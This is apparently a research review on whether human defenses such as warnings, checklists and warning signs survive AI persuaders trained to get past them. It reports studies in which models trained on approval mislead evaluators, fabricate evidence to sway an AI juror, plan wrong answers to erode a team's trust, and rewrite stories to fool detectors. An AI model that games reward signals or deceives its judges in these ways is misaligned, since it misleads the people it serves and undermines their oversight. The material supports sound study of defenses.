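# Whether people's defenses hold against persuaders optimized to defeat them

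## What it means for a defense to hold

People increasingly get answers, arguments and advice from AI systems, and some of it is wrong but convincing. Researchers have proposed many ways to protect them, such as warnings, short courses on manipulation techniques, alerts during a conversation, independent checks and opposing arguments. Nearly all tests of these protections have used text or chatbots that stay the same throughout. But during training, an AI system's answers shift toward whatever its raters accept, so it matters how much protection remains once the system has had a chance to adjust.

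Suppose an insurance company has an AI system answer customers' questions about their policies. Each policy runs to forty pages, and a reviewer has three minutes to accept or reject each answer. Before she started, she was taught that the system's bad answers tend to cite no clause, hedge in odd places, and drift away from the customer's question. In her first month she accepts far fewer wrong answers than her untrained colleagues do. Then the company starts training the system on its reviewers' decisions, rewarding every answer a reviewer accepts. Some months later, every wrong answer cites a clause (sometimes an irrelevant one), reads crisply, and sticks to the question. Does the reviewer's training still help her?

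The *persuader* is the person or AI system whose answer or argument someone has to judge, in this case the AI system. A persuader need not intend to mislead, so a system that merely gives a wrong but plausible answer counts. The *judge* is the person who decides whether to accept the answer. A *defense* is anything that changes what the judge knows, sees or does to reduce the acceptance of false claims. The trainer's lesson changed what the reviewer knows. An alert on her screen would change what she sees, and a rule that she must open the policy and find the clause would change what she does. Making the AI system more honest would also help, probably more than any of these, but it is not a defense in this sense because it leaves the judge unchanged.

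### Four kinds of persuader

How much a persuader can weaken a defense depends largely on whether it knows about the defense and whether it learns from judges' decisions.

| | Does not learn from judges' decisions | Learns from judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not know of the defense** | prompted persuader | approval-trained persuader |
| **Knows of the defense** | informed persuader | defense-trained persuader |

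A *prompted persuader* is an AI whose only preparation is an instruction to mislead or persuade. The reviewer would face one if a researcher instructed the insurance system to argue for a wrong reading of a policy. An *informed persuader* also has the trainer's checklist in its instructions, so it can avoid every item on the list, but it gets no feedback on whether avoiding them works. An *approval-trained persuader* is a model that its developers reward when judges, or a model of those judges, accept its output, whatever defenses the judges have. A *defense-trained persuader* is rewarded when judges who use the defense under test accept its output. It can learn about the defense from the pattern of acceptances and rejections, without anyone describing the defense to it, and what it learns can include things the defense's designers may never have noticed.

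Whether a persuader is approval-trained or defense-trained depends on which defense is in question. A chatbot that learned from the ratings of ordinary users is approval-trained with respect to the reviewer's checklist, because those users had never seen it. The insurance system is defense-trained after some months of learning from reviewers who apply the checklist. The categories also apply to people. A swindler who has read the bank's fraud leaflet is an informed persuader. If he has also tried his story on two hundred customers who had read the leaflet, he is close to defense-trained.

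The scheme draws on computer security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* for researchers who protect machine-learning systems, such as image classifiers, against inputs built to fool them. They ask anyone who proposes a defense to state a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They say that passing a test against an attacker who does not know the defense exists is a bare minimum and gives no reason to expect the defense to survive stronger attacks. By that standard, a good result against a prompted persuader is little more than a first step.

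Their framework also defines what counts as beating a defense. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, the attacker's altered program has to get past the detector and still work as malware. Similarly, a persuader has to get an answer accepted while it is still wrong. If training on the reviewer's decisions led the insurance system to read policies correctly, she would reject fewer of its answers, but the system would not have defeated her checklist.

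An attacker can query an image classifier over and over at almost no expense. Human judges are slow and expensive, they get tired, and they disagree with each other about the same answer. A persuader trained to defeat a defense is therefore harder to build than the corresponding attack on a classifier, so the poor record of classifier defenses does not automatically carry over to people.

### How approval becomes a training signal

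Approval-trained persuaders are common because a standard method of building chatbots produces them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their ratings, score highly. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, often by having people compare two answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward higher scores. RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after a model's initial training; Lambert also describes methods that reward answers whose correctness can be verified. In RLHF, the reward is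 at best a proxy for correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and what the reward model predicts that person would decide. Training directly optimizes the reward model's prediction. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the reward model learned from approval, not from the truth. A model can exploit the difference, so training can produce misleading answers that no developer asked for.

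Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor, like the reviewer, cannot judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) attributes the difficulty mainly to the time that evaluation takes. A user who spent hours inspecting an office could tell how well a robot had cleaned it, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which would miss a mess under the rug. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifts the emphasis to skill, because AI systems may outperform people on most of the abilities a task requires. Volume is a third source of difficulty. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic,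 OpenAI and Google report that AI writes three quarters or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity to overwhelm human review long before the code is too hard for experts to follow. They know of no documented case in which a frontier lab uses scalable oversight protocols in production.

Many scalable oversight methods are defenses by the definition above, since they help the judge. They are also meant to supply the labels and rewards that train the AI, so the AI under supervision is by construction a defense-trained persuader.

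### Miss rate, discernment and general suspicion

The obvious score for the reviewer is her *miss rate*, the share of wrong answers that she accepts. It has no settled name. Wen and colleagues call it the human false positive rate, and Batailler, Brannon and colleagues call it the false-alarm rate in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, a "miss" is the opposite error, rejecting a true claim. Anyone comparing papers has to check which error each paper's term refers to.

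A reviewer may have a low miss rate because she has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones (*discernment*) or because she accepts fewer claims, true and false alike (*general suspicion*). A reviewer who rejects every answer has a miss rate of zero but is useless. *Beyond Belief* (2026) calls general suspicion "indiscriminate skepticism."

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception and memory, pulls the two apart. Picture each answer as leaving the judge with some impression of how credible it is. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so there are two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The judge sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and accepts whatever lands above it. Discernment is the distance between the curves. Suspicion is where the threshold sits. Batailler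 and colleagues give the standard formulas. With $H$ for the share of true answers that the judge accepts and $F$ for the share of false ones (so $F$ is the miss rate):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, a share of 80% becomes 0.84, and a share of 28% becomes −0.58. A larger $d'$ means better discernment. A larger $c$ means that the judge needs more convincing before she accepts anything. (Some papers treat "reject" as the positive response, which flips the sign of $c$. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, who apply the theory to AI overseers, are one example.)

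Suppose a warning that the system makes mistakes lowers the reviewer's acceptance of true answers from 80% to 60% and of false answers from 50% to 28%. The last row of the table shows a different intervention that reduces her acceptance of false answers by the same amount without changing her acceptance of true ones.

| | True answers accepted ($H$) | False answers accepted ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
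| Before the warning | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| After the warning | 60% | 28% | 0.84 | +0.16 |
| A defense that improves discernment | 80% | 28% | 1.42 | −0.13 |

The warning cut the miss rate by 22 points but left $d'$ unchanged. The reviewer tells true answers from false ones no better than before; she has only raised her threshold for accepting them. A report that gave only the miss rate would make the warning look like a success. Cruder scores can also mislead. If she sees a hundred true and a hundred false answers, she gets 130 decisions right before the warning and 132 after it, and the gap between her acceptance rates for true and false answers grows from 30 points to 32. Both measures show a small improvement even though her ability to tell true from false is the same.

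General suspicion is sometimes useful. The warning is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer gets the company sued and rejecting a right one only leads to a phone call. Its value also depends on how often the system is right. If the system is right nine times in ten, then out of 1,000 answers the warning leads people to reject 22 more wrong ones and 180 more right ones.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same width, as Batailler and colleagues point out. If the widths differ, moving the threshold can change $d'$ even though the judge's discernment stays the same. $d'$ also becomes infinite when a judge makes no errors, so researchers have to adjust perfect scores slightly before calculating it. A small difference in $d'$ between two groups of judges is therefore weak evidence that their discernment differs.

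### Adaptation and graceful degradation

In the bell-curve picture, a persuader that adapts successfully moves the curve for wrong answers toward the curve for right ones. If training moves it by 0.58 for both warned and unwarned reviewers, an unwarned reviewer accepts 72% of wrong answers, up from 50%, and a warned one accepts 50%, up from 28%. Discernment drops to about 0.25 for both. The warning still prevents 22 misses in every hundred wrong answers, still makes reviewers reject 20 more right answers in every hundred, and still doesn't help them tell the two apart. It has held up in the sense that it still lowers the miss rate, but rejecting a random share of all answers would also do that, however the persuader adapted.

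So the benefit worth tracking is the discernment that a defense adds, compared with undefended judges who face the same persuader. Plot that benefit against the amount of adaptation, counted in, say, rounds of training against defended judges. Write $B_0$ for the benefit before any adaptation and $B_\infty$ for whatever remains after a great deal of it. If each round removes half of what can be removed, the benefit after $a$ rounds is

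$$B(a) = B_\infty + (B_0 - B_\infty)\,2^{-a}$$

Two hypothetical defenses both add 0.60 to $d'$ at first, but $B_\infty$ is zero for one and 0.25 for the other.

| Rounds of adaptation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit falls to zero | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Benefit levels off | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

*Graceful degradation* is the pattern in the bottom row, where the benefit shrinks gradually as the persuader adapts but does not fall to zero. The benefit in the top row also shrinks gradually, but a gradual decline alone is not enough. The two defenses look identical before the persuader adapts, and a small experiment could easily fail to distinguish them after one round, so measuring how much benefit survives requires a persuader that has had several rounds to adapt. Real curves may be less smooth. The benefit could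 collapse all at once when the persuader finds the right trick. It could also go below zero if judges who trust their checklist accept a polished wrong answer that an untrained colleague would have questioned.

A floor under the curve would presumably come from some difference between right and wrong answers that the persuader cannot remove while the answer stays wrong. Wrong answers can also have clause numbers and crisp prose, so those don't qualify. The wording of the policy is a better candidate, because a reviewer can read the clause in the original document, which the system cannot rewrite. Even then, the system's errors could shift toward clauses that are long, ambiguous or slow to find, and the reviewer still has only three minutes.

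## How training fits a persuader to its judges

### What the loop rewards

In its version of RLHF, the insurance company trains a reward model on reviewers' decisions to accept or reject answers, then trains the system on the reward model's scores. The company can repeat the cycle whenever it has decisions on the newer answers.

The policy affects the reward only through the reviewer, who has three minutes with it. If she catches a wrong answer, the system loses reward, but if she misses it, the system gets the same reward as for a correct one.

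Suppose a system is trained on questions it cannot answer correctly, so everything it writes about them is wrong. At the start, 90% of its answers are clumsy, and reviewers accept 20% of them. The other 10% happen to be convincing, and reviewers accept 70% of those. Suppose also that each round of training makes a type of answer more or less common in proportion to how often reviewers accept it.

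| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy wrong answers | 90% | 72% | 42% | 17% |
| Convincing wrong answers | 10% | 28% | 58% | 83% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 34% | 49% | 61% |

The reviewers are as careful after three rounds as they were before. They still accept 20% of the clumsy answers and 70% of the convincing ones, but they now see far fewer clumsy ones. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the system's wrong answers vary and the judge catches some kinds more often than others.

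Training on approval can also make a system more accurate. Suppose it starts out right half the time, reviewers accept 80% of its right answers, and its wrong answers have the same nine-to-one mix. Three rounds then raise the share of right answers from 50% to about 92%. But the miss rate also rises, and reviewers accept 61% of the remaining wrong answers, just as in the table.

Real training produces new kinds of answers as well as changing the mix of old ones, and the reward model only approximates the reviewers. A trick that works on the reward model fools people only if they share its weakness, so the mismatch sometimes protects them. Wen and colleagues describe a summarizing model that earned a high score on an automatic measure with barely readable summaries, which would have fooled no human reader. But the two often share weaknesses, since the reward model learned from people, and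 hurried people tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), exploiting imperfect rewards may be a source of several familiar chatbot habits, including long-windedness, overconfidence and a readiness to agree with the user.

### The experiment of Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues tested whether the loop ends up misleading real people. They used two tasks with known right answers, so they could compare what people accepted with what was true.

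In the question-answering task, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to each question, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, an average of 34.

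The judges of the question-answering model were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply went along with the model. They paid more for correct verdicts. No judge knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, or judged the same question twice.

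The experiment had three training runs, each with its own reward signal:

- For one question-answering run, the reward model imitated people who had judged answers and arguments with no time limit.
- For the other, it learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two chatbots and pick the better one.
- Programming had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues built a stand-in. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The model therefore earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

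The programming stand-in, which checked whether a program passed two easy tests, imitated the students well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between the students' own verdicts. Actual correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49.

| Training run | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
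| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's accuracy barely changed in any of the three runs. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise cannot be due to the model failing different questions. The error rate counts both kinds of mistake. After the run on untimed ratings, it was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

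The same figures show whether training made all outputs more convincing or only the wrong ones. Approval counts the right outputs that evaluators accepted plus the wrong ones they accepted. The error rate counts the right outputs they rejected plus the wrong ones they accepted. If the share of right outputs stays the same, then

$$\Delta(\text{wrong and accepted}) = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error}}{2} \qquad \Delta(\text{right and accepted}) = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{error}}{2}$$

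Nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. For programming, the share of outputs that were wrong and accepted grew by about 14 points, while the share that were right and accepted did not change. The corresponding changes were about +8 and +1 points for the Chatbot Arena run, and about +11 and −5 points for the run on untimed ratings. These numbers are rough because correctness changed a little. In the bell-curve picture, the curve for wrong answers moved toward the curve for right ones, so discernment fell. A shift in the evaluators' threshold is not a plausible explanation, since they did not know which version of the model they were judging.

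The evaluators did not try less hard with the trained model, either. The readers used their full three minutes on both versions. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the run on untimed ratings, 76% in the Chatbot Arena run and 90% in programming. With only ten programmers, the programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

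### What changed in the outputs

Before training, the question-answering model often made obvious mistakes when it argued for a wrong option. It cited irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for one option, and its remaining reasoning errors were subtler. It invented evidence that looked authoritative, or quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to fit. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with a series of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

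After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them harder to read. The students therefore relied less on following the logic and more on running tests, which the incorrect programs then passed. In one example, the trained model's program got past the evaluator by passing every test they thought of, though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also stopped writing code that crashes on unusual inputs, a warning sign the students had learned to look for first.

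Nobody had told either model to mislead, and the training data contained no instructions in deception. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of misbehavior in a model's internal activations. In earlier research, the method had almost perfectly separated the good and bad programs of a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions (99.3%, where 50% is guessing). On the models trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. This is one reason to doubt that a defense tested on planted or prompted deception will work on a persuader trained for approval.

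### The control run and the dispute over the code

Wen and colleagues also trained the same models on correctness. The question-answering model earned a reward only for a right answer, and the programming model only for a program that passed every test. People then judged answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The miss rate increased far less than it had under the three rewards that imitated people.

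Only the question-answering model's choice of option counted, so training did not push it to write good arguments, and its arguments became so unconvincing that evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Approval therefore understated this model's progress, whereas it had overstated the progress of the other runs. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This is presumably because it is easier to have good reasons to trust a program that passes every test.

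The control run suggests that the reward caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant part of the findings, because the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to game. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They did not repeat the human evaluations. They still consider it clearly true in theory, and already seen in practice, that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

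The criticism is consistent with the calculation about clumsy and convincing answers. If a bug keeps a model from finding right answers, training can only select among wrong ones, and the miss rate climbs while accuracy stays flat. A working setup would also let the model earn reward by being right. Wen and colleagues took their control run as a sign that their implementation was sound, but it does not settle the matter, because a reward for correctness leaves the model little to exploit even if the setup has other flaws.

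Whatever the bugs did to the training, evaluators with time, incentives and the source text accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones. So the experiment is decent evidence that training for approval can lead models to make errors that people miss, but poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. The models were also small ones from 2023, and the evaluators had only their own skill as a defense. They gave a single verdict on each output, and Wen and colleagues suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

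### Selecting replies that move people

Persuaders trained for approval mislead people as a side effect. Other researchers have optimized for persuasion on purpose. In the largest such experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which typically lasted nine minutes.

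Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, which had no detectable effect (+0.26 points). The other used a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would move the person. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. This method searches over the language model's possible replies without changing the language model.

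The search added an average of 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two openly available Llama models that had not been extensively refined. The smaller one, which has eight billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model. The gain was only 0.63 points on commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, and there was no gain in one of the two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models give more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

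Selecting replies for persuasiveness lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models by 2.22 points. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations raised it by 4.89 points but did not make them more persuasive. The difference in accuracy was larger between two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues treat these as equal in scale, differing only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and fact-checking rated 12.53 points fewer of its claims accurate. OpenAI does not publish the details of that training, so outsiders cannot tell what caused either change.

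When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of factual claims did predict persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion, and a model instructed to load its replies with facts was 27% more persuasive than one told simply to persuade. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product, because a model that has to produce many claims will produce more inaccurate ones.

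In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and selection, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims in about nine minutes, compared with about one on average. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in one study a month later, 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion remained.

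This experiment measured agreement with political opinions, which are not true or false in the way a policy answer is, so it yields no miss rate. Participants also had no warnings, alerts or fact-checks, so it measures how far people without these defenses move when a persuader adapts to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems outperform even expert human persuaders.

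### Training against an artificial listener

Collecting tens of thousands of human conversations is expensive, so some researchers train persuaders against another language model that plays the listener. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) turned 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey court into games. A small model plays the prosecutor and sends three messages to a larger model playing a juror, which reports after each message how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence it cites that isn't on the list is fabricated. The prosecutor is rewarded for how much the juror's belief in guilt has risen by the end, regardless of how it achieved this, and gets a small bonus for a correct output format.

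The two main prosecutor models at first raised a "stubborn" juror's belief in guilt, which started at 10%, by 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 86, close to the maximum possible. Fabrications per trial against this juror increased more than fourfold, from about one to more than six. The prosecutors also used over 25% more distinct manipulative strategies per trial, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressing the juror to change its belief. These behaviors carried over to two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

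The trained prosecutor fabricated evidence in 73% of trials with a neutral juror, who began at 50%, and in nearly all trials with the stubborn juror. A juror who is hard to move is a rough model of general suspicion. In this experiment, at least, training against suspicion produced more fabrication, and the prosecutor still persuaded the suspicious juror.

Honest methods could succeed too. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 transcripts and found that misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger changes in belief, but logical appeals were also associated with larger changes. The reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could settle on whichever tactics were easiest to find.

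Wei and colleagues tested whether the prosecutor models knew they were making things up by collecting fabricated claims and asking the models whether each was a true fact about the case. The further training had progressed, the more often a model accepted the same fabricated claims as true, and it did worse still when asked in the middle of its own argument. Yet any given version of the model found fabrications from later in training easier to spot. Some of the fabrication therefore looks like error that training happened to reward, and a listener who looks for signs that a persuader knows its claims are false may find none.

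Wei and colleagues also tested several ways of keeping the prosecutor honest. Describing the forbidden strategies in its instructions, or first training it on clean examples, helped at the outset, but the benefit faded as reinforcement learning continued. Its written reasoning sometimes showed that it could tell which strategies were forbidden, yet it used them anyway. Training it to recognize fabrications made it nearly perfect at that task but barely changed its conduct. A direct penalty for each forbidden strategy worked better. Over 200 steps it reduced their use by 57% and 55% in the two models, with coercion falling more than distortion, but it also limited the gain in persuasiveness to about 27%. Adding clean demonstrations from a stronger model improved both results.

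All these numbers depend on the same language model, which played the juror, counted the manipulative strategies and supplied the penalties. A prosecutor that learned to distort evidence in ways this model doesn't label would wrongly appear to have become less manipulative.

Cheng and You (2025) report in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that reinforcement learning makes even small models significantly more persuasive.

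It is less clear how much of that skill is general. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a persuader whose skill carried over to listeners it had not trained with, but those listeners were also AI models. Such a persuader may have learned something about argument, or it may have learned quirks that AI listeners share. If it learned the quirks, its success is weak evidence that it could persuade people.

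### Planning against a model of people's trust

One way around the problem is to build the artificial listener from data on real people and then test the result on people. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Lie* with 25 teams of three university students, who played a trivia game alongside an AI assistant. In each of 25 rounds, the students answered a question individually, saw the AI's answer, discussed the options, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it had placed on whoever was right, and then the students saw the correct answer.

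For the first ten rounds, the AI gave right answers 75% of the time. From the eleventh round on, it secretly worked against the students. It had a model of how teams shift their trust after seeing each player succeed or fail, and in each round a planning algorithm used that model to choose between a right and a wrong answer. A wrong answer that loses the team's trust makes the AI's later wrong answers less harmful, so the algorithm had to consider later rounds. All the AI's influence came from its record and its choice of when to be wrong, not from clever arguments.

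Musaffar and colleagues built two versions of the attack. One used a formula from earlier psychological research that bases trust on counts of past successes and failures. The other used a small neural network fitted to the teams' behavior. The 13 teams that faced the neural-network version scored significantly worse than they had in the first ten rounds (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the formula-based version also scored lower, but by an amount that chance could explain (p = 0.12). The evidence of harm therefore rests mainly on 13 teams, or 39 students. The version fitted to the teams' behavior did more damage than the one based on psychological theory (p < 0.05).

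Unlike the insurance reviewer, these students learned the right answer after every round. That feedback served as a defense, and the neural network had learned from teams that received it, so this AI teammate was close to a defense-trained persuader. The feedback helped somewhat, since teams facing the neural-network version gave the AI's answers fewer and fewer points as its errors accumulated. But Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the distrust came too late to prevent the damage, and the teams did not learn to rely more on their best human player instead.

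A change in the students' concentration over the game could have caused some of the drop, because each team's first ten rounds served as its baseline and no team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant. Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world. The planner needs feedback after each round on who was right, and outside a trivia game that feedback often comes late or not at all.

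## Defenses that rely on warning signs

Much of the advice people get about misleading text amounts to a list of things to watch for, like the reviewer's checklist. A *warning sign* is a feature of a text that judges treat as evidence of error or deceit. It helps only while it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

### How quickly a sign wears out

Suppose half of the insurance system's wrong answers cite no clause. Reviewers who know this sign catch 90% of those answers. They catch 20% of the wrong answers that do cite a clause, so they catch 55% overall. Each round of training again reweights the wrong answers by how often reviewers accepted them. They accepted 10% of the answers with the sign and 80% of those without it. After one round, wrong answers without the sign are eight times as common as wrong answers with it, and the catch rate falls to 28%. After two rounds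 they are 64 times as common, and the catch rate is 21%. After $n$ rounds it is

$$C(n) = 20\% + \frac{70\%}{1 + 8^{n}}$$

The floor is 20%, the share reviewers catch without the sign, for example because an answer contradicts a policy they happen to remember.

A less attentive team, one that catches only half of the answers with no citation, gets a different curve.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
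|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, attentive team | 55% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Catch rate, less attentive team | 35% | 32% | 28% | 26% |

Training on a team's decisions removes a warning sign faster when the team is better at using it. The two teams catch almost the same number of wrong answers over the four columns, because the attentive team gets most of its benefit before the system adapts.

The calculation assumes that some wrong answers lack the sign before training. If every wrong answer had to carry it, training would have no answers without it to select. Whether a warning sign lasts therefore depends on whether a wrong answer can lack it. The 20% floor may not be permanent either. If part of it comes from other signs, such as clumsy phrasing, training can remove those in the same way.

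### Signs people pick up on their own

People rely on warning signs even when nobody has taught them any. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were judging authorship rather than truth, but the study shows what happens when a system learns which signs its readers use.

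In the three main experiments, participants correctly told AI texts from human ones 50% to 52% of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing. Paying them for accuracy or telling them the right answer after each text didn't help. But they agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they were using some of the same cues. A few of these were sound. Participants took nonsensical or repetitive text as a sign of AI, and the AI texts did have more of it. But they also suspected AI when they saw grammatical mistakes, long words or unusual word pairs, all of which were more common in the human texts. They took talk of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human writer, though both were about equally common in AI and human texts.

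Jakesch and colleagues then built models to predict these verdicts and used them to select the AI texts that readers were most likely to take for human. New participants judged 65.7% of the selected texts to be human, compared with 51.6% of ordinary AI texts and 51.7% of human-written texts. Jakesch and colleagues call the selected texts "more human than human." If a human text judged human counts as a hit, readers' $d'$ for telling human texts from the selected AI texts was about −0.36, so they would have done better to ignore their impressions.

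The models behind this selection predicted an individual verdict correctly only about 58% of the time. That was enough, presumably because there were many texts to choose from and readers all tended to err in the same direction. The texts came from AI models of the GPT-3 generation, so the percentages are out of date.

### An attack aimed at the wrong judge

Readers do better with a sign that has research behind it. Psychologists who study lying have found that true accounts tend to contain more detail than invented ones, and that ordinary people get better at spotting lies when they rate only how detailed a statement is. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested this on 505 short personal stories, 243 written by people who had lived through the events and 262 made up by other people from brief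 summaries of real events.

Readers who rated the stories directly for truthfulness could not tell the true ones from the false ones. Readers who rated only how detailed the stories were scored the true ones 0.30 standard deviations higher, a real but modest difference, well below the 0.97 found in an earlier study of the same method.

Kleinberg and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite each made-up story in two ways. For one version, they told it that human readers would take detail as a sign of truth. For the other, they described a simple program that classifies stories by counting words, and listed the ten words and phrases that most affected its classifications.

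| | Original stories | Rewritten to fool readers | Rewritten to fool the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers: gap in rated detail, in standard deviations | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| Program: accuracy (50% is guessing) | 64% | 63% | 51% |

Each rewrite left its target judge doing no better than guessing and barely affected the other judge. The rewritten stories were still invented, and a separate group of readers found that they fitted the original summaries as well as the first versions had. So the attack meets Carlini and colleagues' standard for defeating a defense.

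GPT-4o was an informed persuader here, with one attempt per story, and a single sentence about what readers look for was enough to reduce the readers' advantage. But that advantage was small to begin with, so it could not fall much, and nobody had warned the readers that some stories might be doctored. Kleinberg and colleagues think a warning might have weakened the attack.

The off-target results suggest keeping the sign secret or using two judges that look for different things. Using two judges is more promising, because secrecy won't last against a defense-trained persuader. If the insurance company ran a word-counting program alongside its reviewers, an attack on one would not defeat the other. But if a system were rewarded only when both accepted its answer, training would push it to fool both, and the experiment included no rewrite aimed at both judges at once.

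### Bad reasoning as a sign

A persuader can easily add a missing citation to a wrong answer without correcting it. Bad reasoning may be a better warning sign because it seems closer to the error itself. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system judged the statement true or false, and participants could change their answer. About half the participants also got a short explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the system's verdicts were deliberately wrong.

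A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed people's minds more than honest ones did. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, were not measurably harder to mislead. Those who said they knew the topic well believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated what they knew.

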